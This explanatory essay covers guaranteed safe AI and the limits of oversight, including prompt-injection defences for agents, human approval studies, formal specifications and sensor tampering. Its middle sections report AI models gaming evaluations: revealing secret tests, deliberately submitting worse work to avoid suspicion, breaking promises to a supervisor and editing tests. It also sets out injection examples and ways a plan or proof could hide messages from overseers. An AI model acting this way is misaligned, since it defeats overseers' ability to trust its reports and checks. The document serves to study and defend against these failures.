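The "proof of humanness" that Tegmark and Omohundro want for social media accounts would not prove that a person wrote a given post. If a service scans a person's iris once and issues a key, that person can later sell the key or hand the account to an AI. A fresh scan for every post would show that somebody was present, but that person could still paste in text from a chatbot. The scheme is more useful for limiting the number of fake accounts, because if each person can get only one key, anyone who wants a million accounts has to buy or rent a million people's keys.

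A person can also sign something that an attacker has helped to write. Under the Agent Payments Protocol, AI agents make purchases authorised by signed "mandates". *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) lists 48 threats to the protocol, and ten of them concern mandates that don't mean what the user intended. For example, hostile text in a shop's catalogue can influence the agent that drafts the mandate, and if the user then signs the draft, the signature is valid.

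### Tracking where data came from

Hostile text of this kind is called a prompt injection. It works because a language model may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction from its user. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, enforces formal rules outside the model, so its security doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

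1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but none of the documents, and writes a short program for the task.
2. A quarantined model reads the documents. It cannot use tools such as email, and can only return values, such as a name or an amount.
3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of which sources each value depends on.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks those sources against a policy and blocks the action if the policy forbids it.

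For an agent that pays a bill, the program might be:

```
invoice = read_file("invoice.txt")                       # untrusted
amount  = quarantined_model("Find the total", invoice)   # untrusted
send_money("Acme Paper", amount)
```

If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the company's bank records to a stranger, the agent won't do it, because the program has no step that sends email. The invoice also cannot change who gets paid, because the user named the recipient, but it does determine the amount.

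A stricter policy can prevent that too. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a tool that checks the whole program before it runs. One of their rules amounts to this:

```
Always: if the agent calls send_money, neither the recipient
        nor the amount depends on an untrusted source.
```

The program above breaks this rule, so CaMeLoT would reject it before the agent opened the file. The checker treats each loop as if it could repeat any number of times, so it may reject some safe programs.

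These defences do well on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues extended it to teams of agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent when each agent used it separately. The remaining weakness was in the requests agents sent each other. In one demonstration, one agent pasted a summary of a database into its request to another, which treated the whole request as trusted. An instruction hidden in the database then made the second agent email job applicants' details to an outsider. Sending instructions and data through separate channels reduced the success rate to zero.

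Strict policies also stop agents from doing useful work. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran 16 banking tasks three times each with GPT-5.2. CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 runs with its policies off. With them on, it blocked every attack but completed only 18. Their own agent completed 36. Its interpreter has a proof in Lean that secret data cannot influence public outputs, except through whether the program finishes. CaMeL has no such proof, and Garby and colleagues found a leak in it. CaMeL labels only the variables that a program actually changes, so it misses the information revealed when a program skips a step because of a secret.

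Across three language models, the new agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks targeted the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. The agent may "endorse" selected data, or treat it as trusted, and it had endorsed this file. If the agent does not endorse the file, the attack fails, but the agent cannot complete the task either. CaMeL's own evaluation had a failure of the same kind. Garby and colleagues call this a semantic limit of such defences.

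The limit applies even when nobody has tampered with a file. Suppose Acme Paper is a genuine supplier and bills the company $900 for paper it never delivered. The user has asked the agent to pay Acme's invoices, the company allows payments of up to $1,000, and the money goes to the account on record. The payment is permitted, but the company loses $900. A true invoice and a false one can have exactly the same text, so no program given only the invoice can pay the first and refuse the second. Accountants add inputs, usually the purchase order and a delivery note. That makes fraud harder, but the delivery note is also just a person's statement that the paper arrived.

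Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a similar weakness. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the privileged model plan for every situation in advance, which preserved up to 57 per cent of the performance of frontier models. An attacker could still disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice, so that the agent followed its planned steps for closing the notice and landed on the attacker's website. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) limits the web requests that each branch of a plan may make, and its system blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks in four benchmarks. These limits help when the deception leads to a request the plan didn't need, but not when it leads the agent to pay a false invoice, because that takes the same request as paying a true one.

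### Asking a person to approve

Designers often leave such cases to the user. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) notes that earlier systems used policies and user confirmation to handle false values in legitimate workflows. How much confirmation helps depends on how well people judge the requests.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give an example. A user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless. In their experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four displays:

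| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

More information clearly helped. The difference between the last two displays may be due to chance, and even with the better one, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They may do worse in everyday use, where nearly all requests are harmless and users have less reason to check closely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the agent had been running with automatic approval, which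 some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day that included seven actions nobody had asked for. The share of these actions blocked was 20 percentage points lower among people who wrote their own rules in advance than among those who approved every action individually. The rule-writers had mostly chosen "ask me" over "allow" or "never", and then said yes when the agent asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in their group, a person had approved 133. Some participants may have been glad of the extra help, but the record of an approval is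 the same whether the person changed their mind or clicked without reading.

A formal check on approvals cannot guarantee that approved actions are harmless. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a criterion under which an agent's changes must match exactly what people approved. The criterion compares the operation and its target, so an agent approved to write to a file could still write something harmful there. Benchmarks can also leave out the weaknesses of human approvers. *Bounded Agents* (2026), for example, simulates the human approval in its tests.

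### People in the world model

If an AI acts among people, its world model has to include what they may do. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and interpretable, and point out that such a model would itself be a general AI. They suggest using nondeterminism instead. The world model contains a set of possible behaviours for each person, without assigning them probabilities, and the proof has to hold for every possible behaviour. The drone's wind model represented gusts in the same way.

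The cost is that a large set may leave the AI with nothing safe to do. Suppose a car is driving beside a pavement where people may be standing anywhere, and any of them may step out at any moment. To be safe whatever they do, the car must be able to stop before any of them could reach its path:

```
r + v / b  ≤  d / u
```

Here *r* is the car's reaction time, *v* its speed, *b* its braking rate, *d* the pedestrian's distance from the car's path and *u* the pedestrian's speed. Suppose the car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, and the pedestrian is 1 metre from the car's path. At a fast walk of 2 metres per second, the pedestrian reaches the path in 0.5 seconds, just as the car begins to brake. Only a speed of zero satisfies the formula, so the car can never move. If pedestrians never exceeded 1 metre per second, the car could drive at up to about 13 kilometres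 an hour.

IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard for automated vehicles, avoids this result by having developers consider the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. It lists quantities that need limits, such as speeds and accelerations, but does not set those limits. If developers decide that a person walking along a pavement will not enter the road within the next 2.5 seconds, the car can drive at 50 kilometres an hour, because it can stop in that time.

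The new proof is as valid as the old one, but it covers fewer situations. The model now assumes that people don't step out without warning, although they sometimes do. If a child runs after a ball, the car may hit the child without violating its specification. Human drivers rely on much the same assumption, and traffic would be impossible without it. Developers should still publish the limits they choose and measure how often real pedestrians exceed them, since "reasonably foreseeable" is partly a judgement about which accidents society will accept.

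A human approver modelled as nondeterministic adds little to a worst-case guarantee. The model allows the approver to do anything, including approve every request, so the proof has to show that the system is safe even then. For approval to strengthen the guarantee, the engineers must assume that people refuse unsafe requests, but Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved between 24 and 55 per cent of such requests.

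Large groups are easier to model than individuals. An electricity company cannot know when one household will boil a kettle, but it can forecast the demand of a million households fairly well, because individual choices largely average out. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on individuals' actions in ways that do not average out.

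### Writing down what people want

People also supply the specification. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. His example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops any number that appeared twice. A program can be proved to meet a precise specification of either reading, but the proof does not show which reading the user meant.

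Experts can miss mistakes even when they know what a program is for. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists share:

```
Every element of the result is in both lists.
No element of the result appears twice.
```

Expert reviewers rated one specification for finding the elements that lists share as "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because it doesn't require the result to include every shared element. An automated check found the gap by altering correct answers and testing whether the specification rejected the altered versions. Such a check can catch omissions, but it needs examples of correct answers from somebody who knows what the user wants.

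Specifications for machines that act over time are even harder to read. They often use temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". *STL* (2023) asked 62 people whether specifications in one such logic would keep a simulated agent safe and let it finish its task. On average they were right 45 per cent of the time. They tended to accept specifications, including faulty ones, and those trained in formal methods were overconfident. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) surveyed people familiar with temporal logic and found that they also made errors when writing it. Contradictions can also be hard to see. An engineer interviewed at Bosch for *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023) said that the contradiction in "x < 10 and x > 20" is easy to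 spot, but that it is much harder to spot when one *x* is replaced by a *y* and the link between *x* and *y* is somewhere else.

People seem to do better with concrete cases. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri helped develop, generates several programs from a request, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and has the user identify the right output. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, so it is uncertain how well this would work for a power grid.

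A specification for a power grid also has to serve people who want different things. Suppose that in a shortage the operator must cut off one of three districts, and each has equally many voters:

| Voters in | First choice to cut off | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | District 1 |
| District 2 | District 3 | District 1 | District 2 |
| District 3 | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 |

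Two thirds of voters would rather cut off District 2 than District 3, two thirds would rather cut off 3 than 1, and two thirds would rather cut off 1 than 2. A majority would therefore rather cut off a different district, whichever one the specification names. This is Condorcet's paradox, and it arises even when everyone votes honestly. A proof can show that a computer counted signed ballots correctly, but not that the voters voted honestly or that majority voting was the right procedure.

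Ammann's 2026 plan for ARIA treats this as a research problem. It calls for ways to let diverse groups deliberate about acceptable risks, and for bargaining methods that combine their preferences even when those preferences are only partly known. In the example, the bargain might be that the districts take turns. Ammann wants a specification "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". That aim is reasonable, but a verifier cannot check whether a specification meets it.

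She does not expect a usable specification for some systems. In her reply to critics, she writes that guaranteed safe AI is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally. Whether advice harms somebody can depend on that person's health, finances or plans.

Ammann argues that a specification, where one is possible, has the advantage of being explicit, so different people can inspect it and object. She contrasts this with Constitutional AI, in which a developer trains a model on written principles but cannot easily tell how they affect its behaviour. The advantage is real, since the developers of the self-driving car would have to write down their figure of 2.5 seconds, and a parents' group could challenge it. But the experiments with temporal logic suggest that auditors would need to see specific cases that the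 specification permits, such as the child and the ball, as well as the published formulas.

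## When the AI can change the evidence used to check it

The farmers who covered rain gauges in Colorado had to drive out to them, but an AI that runs physical equipment may already control things that affect its own sensors. If its instructions specify what the readings should be, falsifying the readings may be the easiest way to follow them.

### The plan that passes

Suppose an AI runs the cooling system of a storage tank and looks for the cheapest plan under which every thermometer reading stays at or below 15 degrees. It considers three plans for the next hour:

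| Plan | Cost | True temperature | Reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the cooler at full power | $40 | 13 | 13 | Pass |
| Run the cooler at half power | $20 | 16 | 16 | Fail |
| Turn off the cooler and spray the thermometers with cold water | $1 | 22 | 12 | Pass |

The AI chooses the last plan, which lets the tank get hotter than the other two plans would. A verifier can produce a valid proof that this plan satisfies the rule. A better world model would not help, because even a perfect one would predict a reading of 12 degrees.

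Ordinary thermometer errors are less dangerous because they don't depend on the plan. But an AI that compares plans by their readings will choose one that makes the thermometers read low whenever such a plan is available and easy to carry out. As Goodhart's law suggests, the error rate that engineers measured in normal operation then no longer predicts how often the thermometers will be wrong. An ordinary search for the easiest plan that passes the check is enough to cause this, even if the AI has no wish to deceive.

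### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI operates many sensors and machines to protect a diamond. A trained predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions, and generates the footage that would follow. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI searches for actions that this model rates highly.

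Some of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. Such a plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still show a diamond. Christiano and colleagues favour installing many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool them all.

The predictor may contain the missing fact, because to predict correctly what a tampered camera will show, it has to account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a "reporter", an addition to the predictor that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The calculations may differ even when the footage is the same, so the reporter would have more information than the footage provides.

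The reporter is hard to train because people can supply reliable answers only for plans they understand, and at least two kinds of reporter would fit those answers. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's calculations into an answer, while a "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the plan.

| | Simple plan, diamond safe | Simple plan, diamond obviously stolen | Complicated plan, diamond stolen but still on camera |
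|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable human answer | Yes | No | None |
| Direct translator | Yes | No | No |
| Human simulator | Yes | No | Yes |

Both reporters get every training question right, so they receive the same score. More questions of the same kind won't separate them, because the two agree wherever people know the answer. Adding the complicated cases would make things worse, because people would label the stolen diamond "yes" and training would then favour the human simulator, which reproduces their mistake.

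Training might still produce the direct translator, for instance if it were simpler, but nobody has shown that it would. The Alignment Research Center held a contest for better ideas, and its *ELK prize results* describes one proposal that uses two worlds with identical footage, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so the trainers would reward reporters whose answers differ. That rules out a pure simulator, but it would also reward a reporter whose answers varied with some irrelevant fact off camera. The center's next approach, described in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, was to look for cases where the predictor expects to see a diamond for a different reason than in the cases people understand.

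### When tampering pays

Researchers had already studied this problem in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways to cheat. An agent can alter the program that computes its reward, or it can feed that program false information. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

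Their method is to draw arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. The tank has two such paths:

```
Intended:   action → tank temperature → reading → reward
Tampering:  action → water on the thermometers → reading → reward
```

If engineers remove an arrow that only the second path uses, the incentive to spray the thermometers disappears. The method can prove that an incentive is absent but not that one is present, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a standard agent "may" have an incentive to tamper with its inputs.

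In 2022 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne went further, arguing that a sufficiently advanced agent probably would tamper. Cohen explains their thought experiment in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen is consistent with its reward being either the number on the box or the number the camera reads. It could test which is right by holding a card with a "1" on it in front of the camera. If the card earns a high reward, the agent has a reason to keep it there and to stop anyone from removing it.

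The argument has six premises, which in simplified form are:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as people do.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the camera hypothesis.
4. Testing the two hypotheses is cheap.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out taking control of the reward, some course of action probably achieves it.
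6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat people in a contest if winning is possible.

According to the University of Oxford's summary of the paper, Cohen defends the first premise by pointing out that people can think of the camera hypothesis, so a very advanced agent should be able to as well. He accepts that other premises can fail. The third may well fail for an agent that has only ever played chess, because a world that contains only a chessboard is much simpler to describe than one that also contains a computer. The fourth is doubtful for an agent that cares only about the next few minutes, because an experiment would use up much of that time.

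Alex Turner and Quintin Pope make the more basic objection that rewards shape an agent's habits during training without necessarily becoming its goal. A monk may know that a drug would feel more rewarding than meditation and still refuse it. Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done well without pursuing reward. An agent that has 50 attempts at an unfamiliar video game, for example, has to use the score to work out what counts as success. This is a good answer for agents that keep learning from rewards while in use, but many AI models stop learning when their training ends, and whether they still seek high scores after that is an empirical question. The objection doesn't remove the concern in the tank example, because that AI explicitly searches for plans that produce good readings.

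### Experiments with language models

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, based a test for language models on the vault. They generated short Python programs in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a list that initially contains a diamond. Three checks then measure the hardness and shine of the contents and look for the word "Diamond" in the vault's description. In some programs, the robber takes the diamond and leaves an equally hard rock, while other code fakes the remaining two results. A detector had to distinguish these cases from those in which the diamond was still there. It could train on 5,000 simple programs whose checks were reliable, and on 20,000 harder ones for which it received only the check results.

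Four detection methods beat the simple baselines on this task, but no method made much progress on the most realistic of the four datasets, which contained functions that passed their tests but were wrong. Roger and colleagues also wrote the tampering into the data, so the benchmark measured whether a detector could recognise tampering, not whether an AI would attempt it.

By 2026 there were real examples of AI models manipulating their own evaluations. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects several. When the evaluation group METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

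Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to measure how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. A model that serves its developers and one that serves its grader behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained two copies of each model, each on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. The documents describe what the grader rewards and what the leadership wants but never how an AI responds, so the models can't copy a response from them.

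Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, in a situation where it needed the tool to finish the job. The researchers compared an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
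|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had broken the promise about 87 per cent of the time even before it read any documents, so the documents didn't cause the lying. They made it honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty, even though the leadership supposedly preferred a finished task in that case. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

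The method also detected cheating that other researchers had trained into a model. Redwood Research had rewarded a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b for passing coding tests, and the model had learned to edit the tests. When Højmark and colleagues varied which programming style the grader supposedly preferred, the ordinary model's use of that style shifted by 33 percentage points on average, compared with 86 points for the cheating model. In the same comparison with another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift increased much less, from 2 points to 15.

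These results are good evidence that training can make a language model more responsive to its grader than to its developers. The evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one older model, mostly on short programming tasks, and Højmark and colleagues warn that future models may detect that beliefs have been implanted in them. None of the experiments involved a physical sensor. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about graders and can reach test files through code, whereas the controller of a storage tank may have no information about how people check it. It would have to learn how cold water affects a thermometer from its world model or by trial and error.

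Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5's internal calculations differ between training tasks that are easier and harder to exploit. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. A model's calculations can therefore contain facts about how people check it that don't appear in its answers. This bears on the SmartVault's reporter, but it is much harder to say whether researchers could reliably extract a fact about a diamond.

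### Protecting the evidence

The most direct remedy is to change what the specification is about. Dalrymple and colleagues express safety specifications in terms of the world model, so the tank's rule would concern the modelled temperature:

```
Over readings:  reading(t) ≤ 15       at every time t
Over states:    temperature(t) ≤ 15   at every time t, in the world model
```

The plan to spray the thermometers then fails the check, because the model predicts that the tank will reach 22 degrees. This works only if the model represents the tank's temperature separately from the thermometer readings. If engineers trained a neural network on past readings and called its output "temperature", that variable would represent the thermometer reading, and the plan would pass the check again.

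Everitt and colleagues find a similar condition for rewards based on an agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. Such rewards solve the problem of false inputs only if the reward program interprets the beliefs correctly and observations sometimes reveal whether the task is going well. People know which variable represents the temperature in a model they wrote by hand, but they have to find it in a neural network, which is the same problem as in SmartVault.

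The controller also needs readings to estimate the tank's current temperature, and an earlier action may have distorted them. A runtime monitor can catch an accidental error in the model, but an AI that controls the readings could make them match the model's predictions.

Engineers could instead keep the thermometers out of the AI's reach by giving them their own power supply, tamper-resistant hardware and a water valve that only people can open. In Everitt and colleagues' diagram, this removes the arrow from the AI's actions to the water on the thermometers. The engineers must then assume that no other path exists. An AI that writes maintenance requests might ask a technician to move the thermometers. It might also leave the thermometers untouched and accurate but cool only the part of the tank where they are, much as traders have moved the price that a smart contract reads.

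A third option is to restrict the AI to a few actions, such as eleven power settings for the cooler. Engineers can test what each setting does to the thermometers, but they can't test every hourly schedule for a day, because there are 11²⁴, or about 10²⁵. They therefore have to assume that no sequence of settings has an effect that the individual settings lack, such as covering the thermometers in ice after a long run at full power. The restriction also loses some of the benefit of using a capable AI. The SmartVault, for example, needs complicated plans because simple ones may not stop a sophisticated robber.

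Even a plan that satisfies the specification might carry a hidden message, perhaps instructions for another program. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes requiring a proof that the plan is correct and that no other plan is. The AI can then either give that plan or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit of information. If 1,024 plans were acceptable, the choice among them could carry log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, Ammann would accept an upper limit on the number of bits. Engineers could often make the answer unique by asking for the cheapest plan and adding a rule for breaking ties.

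The one-bit limit assumes that nothing else gets out. A theorem can have many proofs, so the AI could encode a message in its choice of proof, and the checker would have to delete the proof without passing it on. The AI could also send information through how long it takes to answer. The limit also applies to each question separately, so a thousand questions could release a thousand bits.

Requiring a unique plan doesn't fix a bad specification either. Under the rule about readings, the cheapest passing plan for the tank is to turn off the cooler and spray the thermometers. That plan is unique, so an AI restricted to one bit could still propose it.

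## Bounding the error instead of removing it

To keep a storage tank below 15 degrees, an engineer may need only an upper bound on how fast it can warm up, not an exact prediction of its temperature. Defenders of guaranteed safe AI use this argument as their main answer to critics who think the world is too complicated to model. In her reply, Nora Ammann distinguishes accuracy from exactness. A model that predicts a temperature below 50 degrees is accurate whether the true figure is 20 or 49, and that may be enough for a safety proof.

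### A model that allows more than reality

A sound over-approximation of the tank, which has to allow everything the real tank can do, might consist of two rules:

```
Cooler off: the temperature rises by at most 0.2 degrees a minute.
Cooler on:  the temperature does not rise.
```

A controller reads a tank's temperature every ten minutes. If the reading is 13 degrees or more, it runs the cooler until the next reading, which keeps the temperature from rising. If the reading is below 13, the tank can gain at most 2 degrees before the next reading, so it stays below 15. A tank that starts below 15 degrees therefore stays below 15, as long as the readings are right. The proof does not model the sun, the wind or how often somebody opens the hatch, although the temperature depends on all of them.

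Dalrymple and colleagues give a general definition, which links each real state to the model states that represent it. In simplified form:

```
If the real system can go from x to x′, and s represents x,
then the model allows a step from s to some s′ that represents x′.
```

Applying this repeatedly matches every real history with a history in the model. If the model represents every real accident as an accident, and none of the model's histories contains an accident, then no real history does either.

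The model also contains histories that never happen, so a verifier may reject safe plans. If the engineer allowed for warming of 1 degree a minute instead of 0.2, the cooler would have to start at 5 degrees. Some such loss is unavoidable for arbitrary computer programs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that any algorithm that blocks every program with a given dangerous behaviour must also block some programs without it. Omohundro's answer to such results is that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary programs, because they can design systems that are easy to verify.

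### Evidence that a model is sound

The proof about the tank is only as reliable as the limit of 0.2 degrees a minute, which physics can support. Ten tonnes of water need about 42,000 kilojoules to warm by one degree, so warming by 0.2 degrees a minute takes about 140 kilowatts. If the sun, the air and the pumps cannot deliver that much heat between them, the limit holds for well-mixed water. A fire beside the tank could deliver more, so the engineers would have to rule out fires or include them in the model.

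Engineers can also change the tank so that it fits the model. Thicker insulation reduces how much heat can get in, and a fuse limits how much a pump can add. These physical limits are often the best evidence available, because an inspector can check a fuse more easily than a weather forecast.

Temperature records are weaker evidence. One reading that shows faster warming refutes the limit, but years of slower warming do not prove it, because the hottest day may be yet to come. A model can also predict well and still be unsound. Ammann cites Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most people but had no certified limit on its error. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI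 world models in general. A model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but a safety engineer needs to know what happens to a particular car when visibility gets worse.

### How small errors add up

Where engineers can't show that a model is sound, they may still be able to say that it is probably right. Dalrymple and colleagues explain in a footnote how to carry this doubt into the guarantee. Suppose a proof shows that a controller is safe in the model for *n* steps, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then

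```
P(safe for n steps) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ
```

The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε. If it was right at the first step, it is right at the second with probability at least 1 − ε, and so on, so the probabilities multiply. For a controller that takes ten steps a second, an hour is 36,000 steps:

| Chance that the model is wrong at each step (ε) | Guaranteed chance of a safe hour |
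|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69.8% |
| 1 in 1 million | 96.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.6% |

These figures are lower bounds, because a model can be wrong without causing harm. If the tank warms by 0.21 degrees in one minute, the model is wrong, but the tank will almost certainly stay below 15 degrees. A figure of 2.7 per cent therefore means that the proof provides hardly any assurance against failure, not that the system will probably fail.

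Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a short period and verifying it again before the next. With ε at 1 in 10,000, the guarantee is 94.2 per cent for a single minute, but over sixty consecutive minutes it falls to 2.7 per cent again. Short periods help if somebody corrects the model between them, or if the system can stop safely when the model no longer fits.

Measuring ε is difficult too. As with two sensors that fail together, it takes about three million error-free trials to support a figure of one in a million. A controller that takes ten steps a second completes that many in 83 hours, but consecutive steps are not independent, because a road that is wet now will still be wet a tenth of a second later. So 83 hours of driving in dry weather provide no evidence about errors in rain.

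### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for self-driving cars, contains a sound over-approximation simple enough to work through by hand. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) introduced RSS to keep a car from causing collisions, and one of its rules is not to hit someone from behind. The rules don't guarantee absolute safety, because a car with traffic on every side cannot prevent the others from hitting it. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the goal as breaking safety down into concrete conditions that a computer can check and that imply, as a theorem, that the car avoids collisions.

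For two cars driving in the same direction, the rule assumes the worst that its limits allow. The lead car brakes as hard as it can. The following car accelerates as hard as it can until it reacts, and then brakes only as hard as it is sure to manage. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the formula for the smallest safe gap, which in slightly different notation is

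```
gap = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)
```

Here *v* and *u* are the speeds of the following car and the lead car, and ρ is the following car's reaction time. The following car accelerates at no more than *a* and brakes at no less than *b*, and the lead car brakes at no more than *B*. The first two terms give the distance the following car covers before it reacts. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the lead car's.

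Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 3 metres per second squared, *b* is 4 and *B* is 8:

```
gap = 15 + 0.375 + 31.5² / 8 − 30² / 16
    = 15 + 0.375 + 124.0 − 56.3
    = 83 metres
```

In this worst case the following car is never slower than the lead car, so the gap is smallest when both have stopped. If the cars start 83 metres apart, they just avoid touching. The proof requires no prediction of whether or why the lead car will brake.

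Suppose rain reduces the following car's braking to 3 metres per second squared. The third term rises from 124 to 165 metres, and the safe gap rises to about 125 metres. A car that keeps the old gap is 41 metres too close. If the lead car makes an emergency stop, the following car will hit it at about 57 kilometres an hour. The proof is valid, but its assumption that the car can brake at 4 metres per second squared is false.

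Rain would probably affect the lead car as well. If its hardest braking fell from 8 to 6 m/s², the safe gap would be 106 metres, and the following car would still be 23 metres short. The designers could assume wet roads all the time, but other drivers would keep moving into the 125-metre gap this requires. Even 83 metres is a gap of 2.8 seconds, longer than the two seconds drivers commonly learn to leave. The 2017 paper therefore requires the rules to be useful as well as sound, so that a cautious car does not block traffic.

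*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rules, including the case where two cars approach each other in the same lane and both have to brake. Neither theorem supplies the values of *a*, *b* and *B*. Engineers can measure *b* on a test track, but they have to choose *B* for cars they have never seen.

### Bounds learned from data

The formula also requires the distance to the car ahead. If a neural network estimates this distance from camera images, nobody can derive the network's largest error from physics. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, instead derives a limit on the error from past errors.

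Suppose engineers compare the network's estimates with laser measurements on 99 occasions and sort the errors by size. If the 95th smallest error is 4 metres, the next error will be at most 4 metres with a probability of at least 95 per cent. In general, with *n* past errors and an acceptable miss rate *r*:

```
k = (n + 1) × (1 − r), rounded up
P(next error ≤ k-th smallest past error) ≥ 1 − r
```

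The 99 past errors and the next one make 100. If nothing distinguishes the new occasion from the old ones, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95 per cent probability of being among the 95 smallest. This proof holds for any network, however badly trained, though a bad network gets a wide limit.

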